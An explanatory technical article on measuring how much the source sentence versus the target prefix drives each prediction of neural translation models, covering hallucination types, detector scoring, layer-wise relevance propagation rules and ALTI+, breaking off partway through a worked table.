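# Source and target-prefix contribution analysis in neural machine translation

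## Source, target prefix and hallucination in machine translation

Source and target-prefix contribution analysis is a family of methods for working out which input a machine translation system used to produce each word. A neural translation system is a neural network trained on a large collection of sentence pairs. It writes its output from left to right in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts each token from the source sentence and the target prefix, meaning the tokens of the translation written so far. The source contribution is the share of one prediction that a method attributes to all source tokens together. The prefix contribution is the rest, so the two sum to one. Averaging the source contribution over the output tokens gives a score for a sentence.

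Much of the interest in this number comes from hallucination, in which a translation system occasionally produces a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. Researchers had long suspected that a hallucinating system ignores the source and relies on its own earlier words. Nobody could check this directly until *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) measured the relative contributions of the source and the earlier words.

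### One prediction, step by step

Write $x=(x_1,\dots,x_J)$ for the source tokens and $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ for the translation. The model gives the translation a probability that factors into one term per token:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the target prefix, which contains only a start marker at the first step. Contribution analysis concerns one factor of this product.

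The network that computes the factor is usually a Transformer, in which tokens exchange information through attention. An attention head gives each token it can read a weight, and the weights sum to one. It multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix and takes the weighted sum of the results. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) writes out the whole computation in a form that suits attribution. In its notation, one prediction runs as follows.

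1. The encoder turns each source token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (six in the standard base model). The result is $e_1,\dots,e_J$, one vector per source token, each now mixed with information from the other source tokens.

2. The decoder starts from the vector of the latest prefix token, $y_{t-1}$. Its self-attention heads read the vectors of all prefix tokens, and the block then adds its own input back in: $\tilde y^s_t=\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{MHA}^s(y_{<t})+y_{t-1})$. MHA is the combined output of the heads, and the added term is the residual connection. LN is layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

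3. Cross-attention heads read the encoder's vectors:

$$\tilde y_t=\mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{J}F_t(e_j)+b+\tilde y^s_t\Big),\qquad F_t(e_j)=\sum_h W_O^h\,\alpha^h_{t,j}\,W_V^h\,e_j$$

The term $F_t(e_j)$ is the combined contribution of source token $j$ through all the heads. It depends on the attention weights $\alpha^h_{t,j}$ and on the learned matrices $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ of each head $h$. The vector $b$ is a learned constant, and $\tilde y^s_t$ is again a residual connection, which carries the decoder's state past the cross-attention.

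4. A small feed-forward network processes the resulting vector, and the next decoder layer repeats steps 2 to 4. After the last layer, a softmax turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The system chooses a token, appends it to the prefix and moves on to $t+1$. (In practice it usually keeps several candidate translations alive at once, a procedure known as beam search.)

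The sum in step 3 combines the two inputs. In the first decoder layer, the residual term $\tilde y^s_t$ contains only prefix information. From the second layer up, it also contains source information added by the lower cross-attention blocks, so a method has to trace the mixture through all the layers to measure each input's overall contribution.

The prefix in these steps doesn't have to come from the model itself. In forced decoding, a researcher feeds in a given translation and reads off the probability of each of its tokens in turn. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) used forced decoding in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* to find out which source word a model connects with each word of a human translation. The model's most probable next token may differ from the token in the given text, so anyone who reports a contribution under forced decoding should state which of the two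 it explains.

The token probabilities also yield the standard measure of a model's confidence, Seq-Logprob, which is the log-probability of the whole translation divided by its number of tokens:

$$\text{Seq-Logprob}(y)=\frac{\log P(y\mid x)}{T}$$

For the model's own output, this number requires no extra run of the model, because generation already produces every factor of $P(y\mid x)$. Any hallucination detector built on source contribution has to outperform this baseline.

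### Words from the source and words from the prefix

Even in a perfect translation, some words depend little on the source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, analyse a sentence from the European Parliament. The German has "herzlichen Dank, Herr Burtone, für Ihren Bericht" and the English reference has "begin by thanking Mr Burtone for his report". They added a little random noise to the source vectors, left the prefix unchanged, and measured how much the probability of each English token varied. Then they did the reverse. They also used gradients to see which prefix words mattered most.

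The model's vocabulary splits the rare name into "bur", "t" and "one". The piece "bur" depended almost entirely on the source, because nothing in the English so far could suggest that name. The later pieces still depended heavily on the source, but also partly on "bur". The word "by" came mainly from the prefix, above all from "begin", and "thanking" strongly influenced "for". Earlier in the sentence, "gentlemen" followed from "ladies". A reader could guess most of these small words without seeing the German.

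Ferrando and Gállego's group lists particles, postpositions and the final pieces of split words as typical tokens driven by the target prefix. A low source contribution on one token is therefore normal. It can indicate a failure only when the token should depend on the source, or when the contribution is low across most of the sentence.

### Why attention weights are not enough

Cross-attention weights link every output token to the source tokens, but they don't measure the prefix's share, because at each step they sum to one over the source whether or not the source has any influence. They also ignore the size of the vectors they multiply, as Kobayashi and colleagues point out. Suppose one source token has weight 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, while another has weight 0.1 and a vector of length 5. The first adds a vector of length 0.09 to the sum and the second adds one of length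 0.5, so the token with the smaller weight contributes more. If the residual vector has length 4, the decoder's own state outweighs both, which the weights don't show either. Kobayashi and colleagues found a mismatch between weight and vector length in BERT, an encoder-only language model, where the two had a rank correlation of −0.69 for the separator token. Translation models similarly put large weights on the source's end-of-sentence token but take almost no information from it.

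### What counts as a hallucination

Evaluators judge a translation on fluency, which is whether it reads as natural, grammatical text, and adequacy, which is whether it preserves the meaning of the source. A judge can largely assess fluency from the output alone but needs the source to assess adequacy (*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, 2026). Neural systems can fail on adequacy while staying fluent, which makes the failure hard to notice. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) gave several systems a German film subtitle meaning "Look around you". A neural system trained on the Koran returned "Take heed of your own souls", and one trained on software manuals returned "Switches to paused". Older statistical systems more often left German words in the output, which made their errors easier to spot. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine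 Translation* (2019), human judges found that 35% of neural translations of text from unfamiliar domains were fluent but inadequate, compared with 4% of statistical ones.

"Fluent but inadequate" is still a broad category. The taxonomy that most work on source contribution uses comes from Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, who had professional translators annotate 3,415 German-to-English translations. They define a hallucination by its detachment from the source, and they distinguish these types:

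- A fully detached hallucination has no content that the source supports. A German sentence about moving into the rooms and opening the windows to the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."
- In a strongly detached hallucination, a significant part of the content lacks support, but not all of it. A complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm.
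- An oscillatory hallucination contains erroneous repetitions: "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

Oscillatory output can also be fully or partly detached, but Guerreiro and colleagues did not subdivide it because it was rare. One translation can have several labels, so the counts per type add up to more than the number of hallucinated sentences.

Two serious kinds of error are not hallucinations under this definition. An omission, which Guerreiro and colleagues call undergeneration, leaves out part of the source, but the rest of the translation may be faithful. A mistranslation, such as a wrong name or date, is a failed attempt to render something in the source. Koehn and Knowles give an example in which a German verb meaning that police closed in on a man was translated as "stabbed him". The error is bad for the user, but it is not a hallucination under this taxonomy,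 because the wrong verb corresponds to a verb in the source and the rest of the sentence is right.

Other researchers define hallucination differently, and some include omissions. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, state that no canonical taxonomy exists. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) also distinguishes natural hallucinations from those that appear after someone has deliberately corrupted the input. Natural hallucinations are rare on clean text, so early tests of source contribution used artificial ones. Milder hallucinations have become more important with the use of large language models as translators. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, add a "minimally detached" type, in which a fluent and mostly correct translation contains a couple of unsupported words.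 In their example, "its" missile programme became North Korea's in the Dutch translation.

Some of the labels are less reliable than others. When Guerreiro and colleagues' two professional translators annotated the same 400 sentences, their agreement (on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.89 for fully detached hallucinations and 0.86 for oscillatory ones, but only 0.45 for strongly detached ones. A detector's poor performance on strongly detached hallucinations may therefore partly reflect the translators' disagreement about which sentences belong in that category.

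The translators also compared only the source and the output, without seeing what happened inside the network. Guerreiro and colleagues list this as a limitation, but it is an advantage for testing source contribution because the translators' labels and the contribution scores were obtained separately. If the definition of hallucination had included "the model ignored the source", finding low source contribution in hallucinations would have been circular.

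### The low-source-contribution hypothesis

The hypothesis is that a hallucinating model has stopped using the source sentence and is continuing its own text, much as a language model would. If so, source contribution should be low during the hallucination.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, propose exposure bias as a mechanism for hallucination. In standard training, the prefix always comes from a correct human translation, but in use it comes from the model and may contain mistakes. This mismatch, called exposure bias, could teach a model to rely too heavily on its prefix. They trained a system on medical text, then used forced decoding to score correct English translations and random English medical sentences of the same length against source sentences from other domains. The correct translations had clearly higher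 probability only at the first few steps, after which the random sentences did about as well. So if a translation starts wrongly, the probabilities at later steps do little to stop the model from continuing it. Further training with an objective that exposes the model to its own output reduced the hallucination rate on unfamiliar domains from 33% to 26%.

That is suggestive, but Wang and Sennrich measured probabilities, not the influence of either input. The hypothesis also combines two claims. A detector relies only on the weaker one, that hallucinations tend to have lower source contribution than other translations. The stronger claim, that neglect of the source causes hallucinations, could be false even if the detector worked very well.

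### Scoring a detector

Two metrics recur in this literature. Both apply to any score that ranks translations from most to least suspicious. Take ten translations, three of them hallucinations, in order of source contribution (the numbers are invented):

| Source contribution | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination? | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

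ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector ranks a random hallucination as worse than a random good translation. Three hallucinations and seven good translations give 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The hallucinations at 0.30 and 0.35 each score below all seven good translations, and the one at 0.52 scores below five of them. The detector therefore ranks 19 of the 21 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

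Precision at 90% recall is the precision when the threshold is set to catch at least 90% of the hallucinations. With only three hallucinations, the threshold has to catch all three, so it is set at 0.52. At that threshold, five translations are flagged and three of them are hallucinations, so the precision is 60%.

Suppose that good translations were ten times as common, with the same scores. ROC AUC would stay at 0.90, but the threshold would flag 20 good translations along with the three hallucinations, and precision would fall to 13%. Guerreiro and colleagues filled their dataset with translations that looked suspicious, and roughly one in ten is a hallucination. Earlier work put the rate in ordinary in-domain translation at 0.2% to 2%. Precision measured on that dataset is therefore much too optimistic for everyday translation.

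Results also depend heavily on the type of hallucination. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, scored the same German-English translations by how concentrated the raw cross-attention weights are. This score had a ROC AUC of 0.937 for fully detached hallucinations, 0.629 for strongly detached ones and 0.568 for repetitions. Attention weights can evidently detect the most severe hallucinations, even though they do not measure how much the source contributes.

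## Computing contributions by layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a number that a network has produced and divides it among the neurons of each layer, working backwards to the inputs. Each neuron's share is its relevance. Computer vision researchers developed LRP to find which pixels an image classifier relied on. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to a translation Transformer to measure how much each attention head matters, and stopped the calculation at the encoder heads. Voita and colleagues continued the calculation to the source and prefix tokens to obtain a source contribution, which they used to compare prefixes, amounts of training data and training objectives. A later hallucination classifier takes such scores as input.

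### The conservation principle

Write $R_i^{(l)}$ for the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, with layer 1 as the input, and $f$ for the output to be explained. The conservation principle requires every layer to hold the same total:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=f\qquad\text{for every layer } l$$

LRP achieves this one neuron at a time. It splits the relevance of neuron $j$ into messages to the neurons $i$ that feed it, and each of those neurons adds up the messages it receives:

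$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=v_{ij}R_j^{(l+1)},\qquad \sum_i v_{ij}=1,\qquad R_i^{(l)}=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

Voita and colleagues chose LRP because it conserves relevance. The tokens' relevances add up to a fixed total, so they can be read as shares of a prediction, unlike the importance scores that many other methods produce.

The conservation principle doesn't guarantee that the shares are right. A rule that assigned all relevance to the first source token would also satisfy it. Whether the shares are right depends on the fractions $v_{ij}$.

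### The alpha-beta rule, worked by hand

For an ordinary linear layer, input $i$ adds the term $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, where $x_i$ is the input's value and $w_{ij}$ a learned weight. The neuron may also have a learned constant $b_j$, its bias. Voita and colleagues use the alpha-beta rule, which treats positive and negative terms separately:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=R_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}+\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right),\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

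Here $z_{ij}^+$ is the term if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $z_j^+$ is the sum of the positive terms, including the bias if it is positive. $z_{ij}^-$ and $z_j^-$ are the negative counterparts. Both ratios are positive or zero, so no input gets negative relevance. Monotonic activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, pass relevance through unchanged.

Suppose a neuron has relevance 1 and three inputs: source token A adds +3, source token B −2, and a prefix token +1. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the setting Voita and colleagues chose, only the +3 and the +1 count, so the source gets 3/4 = 0.75 and the prefix gets 0.25. With $\alpha=\beta=\tfrac12$, half of the relevance goes to the positive terms and half to the negative. Token A gets ½ × 3/4 = 0.375 and token B gets ½ × 2/2 = 0.5, so the source total rises to 0.875.

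A third option is the epsilon rule, which keeps the signs and divides each term by the sum of all the terms. A tiny constant, epsilon, prevents division by zero. The sum here is 2, so the source gets (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5.

| Rule | Source token A (+3) | Source token B (−2) | Prefix token (+1) | Source share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| α = β = ½ | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
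| Epsilon rule | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three rules conserve relevance, and they give three different source shares for the same neuron.

If a positive bias of 1 is added, the positive terms under $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ sum to 5, so the source gets 0.6, the prefix gets 0.2, and the bias gets the remaining 0.2. Because the bias belongs to neither input, the source and prefix shares now sum to 0.8. Dividing both by 0.8 restores 0.75 and 0.25.

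In a whole network, the result depends on when this division happens. Suppose two neurons each hold relevance 0.5. One has a single source term and no bias, so the source gets 0.5. The other has a prefix term of 1 and a bias of 1, so the prefix and the bias get 0.25 each. Renormalising once at the end gives a source share of 0.67, but leaving the bias out at each neuron gives 0.5. Anyone who publishes these scores should say which method they used. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, suggest testing an implementation by setting all the model's biases to zero and checking that the relevances of the input tokens sum to the output.

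### Softmax, layer normalisation and residual connections

Some parts of a Transformer are not sums of separate terms. In a softmax, for example, every output depends on every input. To obtain terms $z_{ij}$ for such a function $f_j$ with $n$ inputs, Voita and colleagues use a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with a straight-line approximation. They expand around the zero vector but take the gradient at the actual input $x$:

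$$z_{ij}=\frac{1}{n}f_j(0)+\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}(x)\cdot x_i$$

The constant $f_j(0)$ does not come from any particular input, so it is divided equally among the inputs. The alpha-beta rule then turns the terms into shares as before.

For a residual connection this changes nothing. The function is a sum, which is zero at zero and has gradient 1, so the terms are the two values being added. Suppose that in one dimension of the decoder's vector the residual path carries +2 and cross-attention adds +1. The residual path then gets two thirds of that dimension's relevance. If cross-attention adds −1 instead, cross-attention gets no relevance. If both values are negative, the formula with $\alpha=1$ becomes 0/0, and the program needs a convention for that case.

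A softmax over two attention scores, 2 and 0, is less straightforward. The larger score gets a weight of 0.88. At zero input both weights would be 0.5, which is split equally between the two scores, so each receives a constant of 0.25. The gradient part adds 0.21 for the score of 2 and nothing for the score of 0. The totals are 0.46 and 0.25, so the score of 0 gets 35% of the relevance, all of it from the constant. Later methods handle this case differently.

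Layer normalisation poses a similar difficulty. Doubling all its inputs leaves its output almost unchanged, so the gradient terms nearly cancel and the approximation gives little information about which inputs produced the output. The harm to the source share is limited because layer normalisation works within a single token's vector, so it can move relevance between dimensions but not between tokens.

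### From one logit to a source contribution

For the prediction at step $t$, layer-wise relevance propagation starts from a logit, the raw score that the model gives a vocabulary token before the final softmax.

1. Run the model and store all its intermediate values. Find the token with the highest logit (the top-1 logit) and give that logit a relevance of 1. The true total is the value of the logit, but only the proportions matter, so Voita and colleagues scale it to 1.

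2. Propagate this relevance down through the top decoder layer. At the cross-attention, part of it passes to the encoder's output vectors. Store that part. The rest stays in the decoder.

3. Do the same in each lower decoder layer, adding the new encoder relevance to the stored amount. Whatever remains at the bottom belongs to the vectors of the prefix tokens.

4. Propagate the stored relevance down through the encoder layers to the vectors of the source tokens.

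5. Add up the relevances of the neurons in each token's vector. If biases have absorbed some relevance, renormalise.

Suppose a decoder has two layers. The top layer passes 0.4 of the relevance to the encoder and 0.6 to the lower layer. The lower layer passes another 0.2 to the encoder, which leaves 0.4 for the prefix. The source contribution is therefore 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. No single decoder layer conserves relevance, since each passes some to the encoder, but the source and prefix contributions still sum to 1.

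Step 4 only divides the 0.6 among the source tokens. If the encoder conserves relevance, someone who needs only the total source contribution can skip this step.

LRP also passes relevance back through decoder self-attention to the positions of earlier target words, which have their own cross-attention. If source information entered at an earlier position and is used in the current prediction, LRP therefore counts it towards the source. But the identity of the earlier word counts towards the prefix, even if the source led the model to generate that word.

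With $R_t(x_i)$ for the relevance of source token $x_i$ at step $t$, and $R_t(y_j)$ for that of prefix token $y_j$, the definitions are:

$$R_t(\text{source})=\sum_i R_t(x_i),\qquad R_t(\text{target})=\sum_{j=1}^{t-1}R_t(y_j),\qquad R_t(\text{source})+R_t(\text{target})=1$$

"Target" means the target prefix. At the first step there are no earlier target words, so by convention $R_1(\text{source})=1$ and $R_1(\text{target})=0$. This convention raises the average source contribution more for short sentences than for long ones. If every later token has a source contribution of 0.6, a five-token translation averages 0.68 and a 25-token one averages about 0.62. Leaving out the first token is safer when comparing sentences of different lengths. A model may also have a learned vector for the start marker, which can receive relevance at every step. The definition counts this relevance as neither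 source nor target, so the program should drop it and renormalise.

### Why only positive evidence?

The paper justifies $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ mainly in a footnote. In preliminary experiments, Voita and colleagues looked at heatmaps of the contributions and found that $\alpha=\beta=\tfrac12$ did not give "reasonable contribution patterns", but they report no measurements. This is weak support, because a heatmap can look reasonable by matching what the viewer expects of a translation, regardless of what the network did. It is especially weak for a method meant to investigate hallucinations, where the expected pattern may be wrong.

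The neuron worked out by hand gives a better argument against $\alpha=\beta=\tfrac12$. Token B had the only negative term, so it received half of all the relevance, more than token A with its +3. It would still have received half if its term had been −0.01. This setting can therefore give a large share to an input with almost no effect, which may well be why the heatmaps looked wrong.

The epsilon rule avoids this defect but can produce values that aren't shares. If the source adds +3 and the prefix adds −1, the source gets 1.5, or 150% of the prediction, and the prefix gets −0.5. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, every contribution lies between 0 and 1.

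The drawback is that this rule ignores evidence against a prediction. If token B's term changes from −2 to −3, the two source tokens cancel exactly and the neuron's value of +1 equals what the prefix supplied, but the source still gets 0.75. The same could happen in a translation if one source word supports the predicted word and another counts against it. A high source contribution under this rule means that much of the positive evidence came from the source, but the source as a whole may not have supported the word.

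### Which logit to explain

Voita and colleagues always explain the top-1 logit, even in forced decoding, so the score may be for a word that isn't in the given translation. Explaining why a particular word is there requires starting from that word's logit.

Part of a single logit may also have nothing to do with the choice between words, since adding 5 to every logit in the vocabulary leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Explaining the difference between two logits removes whatever they share. Arras and colleagues do this for English verbs, subtracting the logit of the plural form from that of the singular or the reverse. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies the same idea to failures of large language models. For a translation error, the natural pair would be the wrong word and the right one. This shows only which inputs favoured one word over the other, so it is narrower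 than explaining the top-1 logit.

### Computing cost

Each explained token needs its own backward pass, which takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes. For a 20-token source and a 25-token translation, one forward pass gives all the logits, and 25 backward passes give the contributions.

The usual alternative is leave-one-out, which removes one input token at a time and measures how much the output changes. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) reports that such methods need one forward pass per input token, while LRP needs a constant amount of computation. LRP therefore needs much less computation for one prediction from a long text. This advantage mostly disappears for a whole translated sentence, because a single forced-decoding run with one token removed shows the effect on every prediction. In the example, leave-one-out needs about 44 extra forward passes, and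 LRP needs the equivalent of about 50. The better reason to use LRP here is that it gives each token's contribution as a share of the total.

A program can compute a sentence's average source contribution in a single backward pass, because every rule above multiplies relevance by fractions that don't depend on how much relevance arrives. It gives all 25 top-1 logits a relevance of 1, runs the pass, and divides the relevance that reaches the source by 25. This works only if the program doesn't need to renormalise each token separately, and it doesn't produce scores for individual tokens.

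Memory is rarely a problem for translation models of ordinary size, although LRP has to store the intermediate values of every layer. Achtibat and colleagues note that recomputing some of these values reduces memory use, so that it grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers.

### What later rules change

Later researchers have mostly kept LRP's general scheme and replaced its treatment of attention and layer normalisation. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identified these two components as the main reason gradient-based explanations of Transformers are unreliable. They treat the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalisation as constants, so both components become linear and need no Taylor step. All the relevance in an attention head goes to the value vectors (the transformed token vectors that the head averages), and none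 goes to the queries and keys, from which the head computes its attention weights.

Achtibat and colleagues object that this leaves part of the attention mechanism unexplained. Their method, AttnLRP (attention-aware LRP), also sends relevance through the attention weights. Its rules differ from those of Voita and colleagues in four places.

**Linear layers.** AttnLRP uses the epsilon rule in language models, so it keeps negative evidence.

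**Softmax.** AttnLRP still uses a Taylor expansion, but the constant part absorbs relevance instead of being divided among the inputs. If $x_i$ is an attention score, $s_i$ the resulting weight and $R_i^{\text{out}}$ the relevance of that weight, the rule is:

$$R_i^{\text{in}}=x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}}-s_i\sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big)$$

A score of 0 now gets no relevance, instead of the 35% it got in the earlier example. This avoids a numerical problem, because a score of 0 may be the sum of +5 and −5, and the epsilon rule in the next step would divide by that sum. Achtibat and colleagues tried four softmax rules on one passage with the language model LLaMa 2-7b. With AttnLRP's rule, or with constant attention weights, relevances stayed between −4 and 4. Dividing the constant equally, as Voita and colleagues do, produced values around $10^{15}$.

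That result doesn't carry over directly to the original method, because the test used AttnLRP's rules everywhere except in the softmax. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$, the divisor is the sum of the positive terms (5 in this case), so no fraction can exceed 1. But Achtibat and colleagues report that the original variant was unstable in preliminary experiments, and they left it out of their benchmark, so it has no score to compare with AttnLRP's.

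An attention head multiplies queries by keys, then multiplies the resulting weights by values. Both factors of each product depend on the input. Achtibat and colleagues prove that applying the positive-only rule to each factor in turn gives each the full relevance, which doubles the total. Voita and colleagues' method therefore does not conserve relevance inside attention, and Arras and colleagues point out that it restores the total only by normalising afterwards. AttnLRP instead gives each factor half the relevance.

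**Layer normalisation.** AttnLRP passes relevance straight through the division by the standard deviation, which has the same effect as Ali and colleagues' constant.

The rule for products matters most for source contribution. In cross-attention, the keys and values come from the encoder and the queries from the decoder, so how a rule divides relevance among the three partly determines how much goes to the source. The last row of this table follows from the rules by arithmetic and applies to relevance that has reached the output of a cross-attention head.

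| | Voita and colleagues | Ali and colleagues | Achtibat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers | Positive terms only | Signed terms | Signed terms |
| Softmax | Taylor step, constant divided equally | No relevance passes | Taylor step, constant absorbs relevance |
| Products | Full relevance to both factors, then normalisation | All to the values | Half to each factor |
| Layer normalisation | Taylor step | Standard deviation held constant | Same effect as a constant |
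| Part that goes to the encoder | 2/3 if the program normalises once per attention block, 3/4 if after each product | All of it | 1/2 through the values, plus half of whatever the softmax rule passes on |

The same model and sentence could thus have quite different source contributions under the three sets of rules. A threshold such as "below 0.4 is suspicious" is meaningful only for the rules that produced the scores. Comparing sentences under one set of rules is safer. AttnLRP also doesn't give percentages directly. Its relevances can be negative and constants absorb some of the total, so users have to decide how to convert the relevances into shares.

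### Which rules are more accurate?

Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than translation. Achtibat and colleagues removed input tokens in order of relevance and measured the effect on LLaMa 2-7b's next-word predictions on Wikipedia text. On their scale, where higher is better, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and Ali and colleagues' rules scored 7.85. They also compared the methods on Flan-T5-XL, which has an encoder and a decoder like a translation model, using questions whose answers appear in a given passage. The most relevant token was part of the right answer 94% of the time with AttnLRP and 91% with Ali and colleagues' rules. But they explained only the first token of each answer, when there is no prefix yet, so the test couldn't show whether either method divides relevance correctly between source and prefix.

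Other comparisons are less favourable to AttnLRP. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that its rule for products gives different results depending on how the calculation is grouped. For example, the numbers 2, 3 and 4 receive relevances of 6, 6 and 12 when their product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 when it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4). Setting any one of them to zero makes the product zero, so leave-one-out treats them equally. You, Zeng and colleagues also trained BERT to classify reviews and compared relevance with leave-one-out scores. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 with attention weights held constant and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

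Arras and colleagues tested the methods on a model's choice between "is" and "are", which should depend on the verb's subject. They measured how often the subject was among the two most relevant tokens. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was there 88% of the time with AttnLRP and 69% with constant attention weights. For the small version of GPT-2, the order reversed, with 71% for AttnLRP and 74% for constant weights. They could not explain the difference between model families. The best rules for one model may therefore not be the best for a translation system.

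Newer work addresses narrower problems. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier rules lose relevance because they ignore positional encoding, which represents word order. It treats each input as a pair of a token and a position. This should affect how individual tokens rank more than it affects the source share, since a source word's position still counts as part of the source.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes LRP easier to apply to new architectures. Its method runs on the graph of operations that software such as PyTorch already records for computing gradients, and normally processes an operation only after all the relevance from its outputs has arrived. An encoder-decoder model needs this ordering because every decoder layer sends relevance to the same encoder output. Arras and colleagues offer a simpler method for the signed rules. It marks certain factors as constants during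 the forward pass, so that a neuron's relevance equals its value times its ordinary gradient. For AttnLRP, this method ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

AttnLRP is still widely used despite the criticisms. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* adopts it while acknowledging that it relaxes strict conservation, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses its rules to reduce hallucinations in models that process images and text. In translation, *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a large language model to find which parts of a prompt influenced gender-neutral wording. The ranking for the translations excludes the source sentence because its tokens always scored highest, so the results show which instructions and examples mattered but not how much the source contributed.

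## Computing contributions with ALTI+

ALTI+ runs in the same direction as the translation model, whereas LRP works backwards from a finished prediction. It measures how much each vector contributes to the next one in every attention block, then multiplies these shares through the layers. Ferrando and colleagues built it on ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), their earlier method for encoder-only models. The result is a contribution matrix with one row per predicted token and one column per source or prefix token, in which every row sums to one. The source contribution of a prediction is the sum of the source columns in its row.

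### Attention rollout

The idea of multiplying through the layers comes from attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Rollout treats the network as a graph. Each token's vector in each layer is a node, and each edge between neighbouring layers has a weight between 0 and 1. To find how much of an input token reaches an output vector, rollout multiplies the weights along each path between them and adds up the products. Multiplying the layers' matrices of edge weights does this for all pairs of tokens at once.

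Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, write rollout's matrix for each layer as $\tfrac12(I+A)$, where $A$ is the attention matrix averaged over the heads. The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, which therefore always gets half of the weight.

ALTI+ measures the residual connection's share separately for each prediction, because assuming a fixed half would make the source contribution useless. If the residual connection of every cross-attention block got half, the prefix would lose half of its remaining share in each layer. After six layers it would have $0.5^6$, or 1.6%, and every prediction would have a source contribution of 98.4%.

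### Dividing one attention block into shares

Self-attention has the same form as cross-attention: the output at position $i$ is $\tilde x_i=\mathrm{LN}(\sum_j F_i(x_j)+b+x_i)$. Inside the layer normalisation there is already a sum, with one vector $F_i(x_j)$ per token and the residual $x_i$. The obstacle is the division by the standard deviation, which depends on all the vectors together. After the forward pass, however, the standard deviation is a known number $\sigma$, and the other operations can apply to each vector separately:

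$$\mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_j u_j\Big)=\sum_j L(u_j)+\beta,\qquad L(u)=\frac{u-\mathrm{mean}(u)}{\sigma}\odot\gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The equation is exact. The block's output is now a sum of transformed vectors $T_i(x_j)$ and a leftover $\epsilon$ that contains the biases:

$$\tilde x_i=\sum_j T_i(x_j)+\epsilon,\qquad T_i(x_j)=\begin{cases}L(F_i(x_j)) & j\neq i\\ L(F_i(x_j)+x_i) & j=i\end{cases}$$

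In self-attention, the token at position $i$ thus gets credit for the residual connection as well as for what it adds through the heads.

The next step measures how close each transformed vector is to the output. Ferrando and colleagues use the L1 distance (also called the Manhattan distance), which adds up the absolute differences between the entries. They subtract this distance from the L1 length of the output, replace negative results with zero, and divide by the total:

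$$d_{ij}=\lVert\tilde x_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1,\qquad c_{ij}=\frac{\max(0,\ \lVert\tilde x_i\rVert_1-d_{ij})}{\sum_k\max(0,\ \lVert\tilde x_i\rVert_1-d_{ik})}$$

The length $\lVert\tilde x_i\rVert_1$ is also the distance from the output to the zero vector, so a token gets credit to the extent that its vector is closer to the output than the zero vector is.

Suppose that a block's output is (2, 1), with an L1 length of 3, and that three transformed vectors add up to it:

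| Transformed vector | L1 distance to (2, 1) | 3 minus distance | After clipping | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
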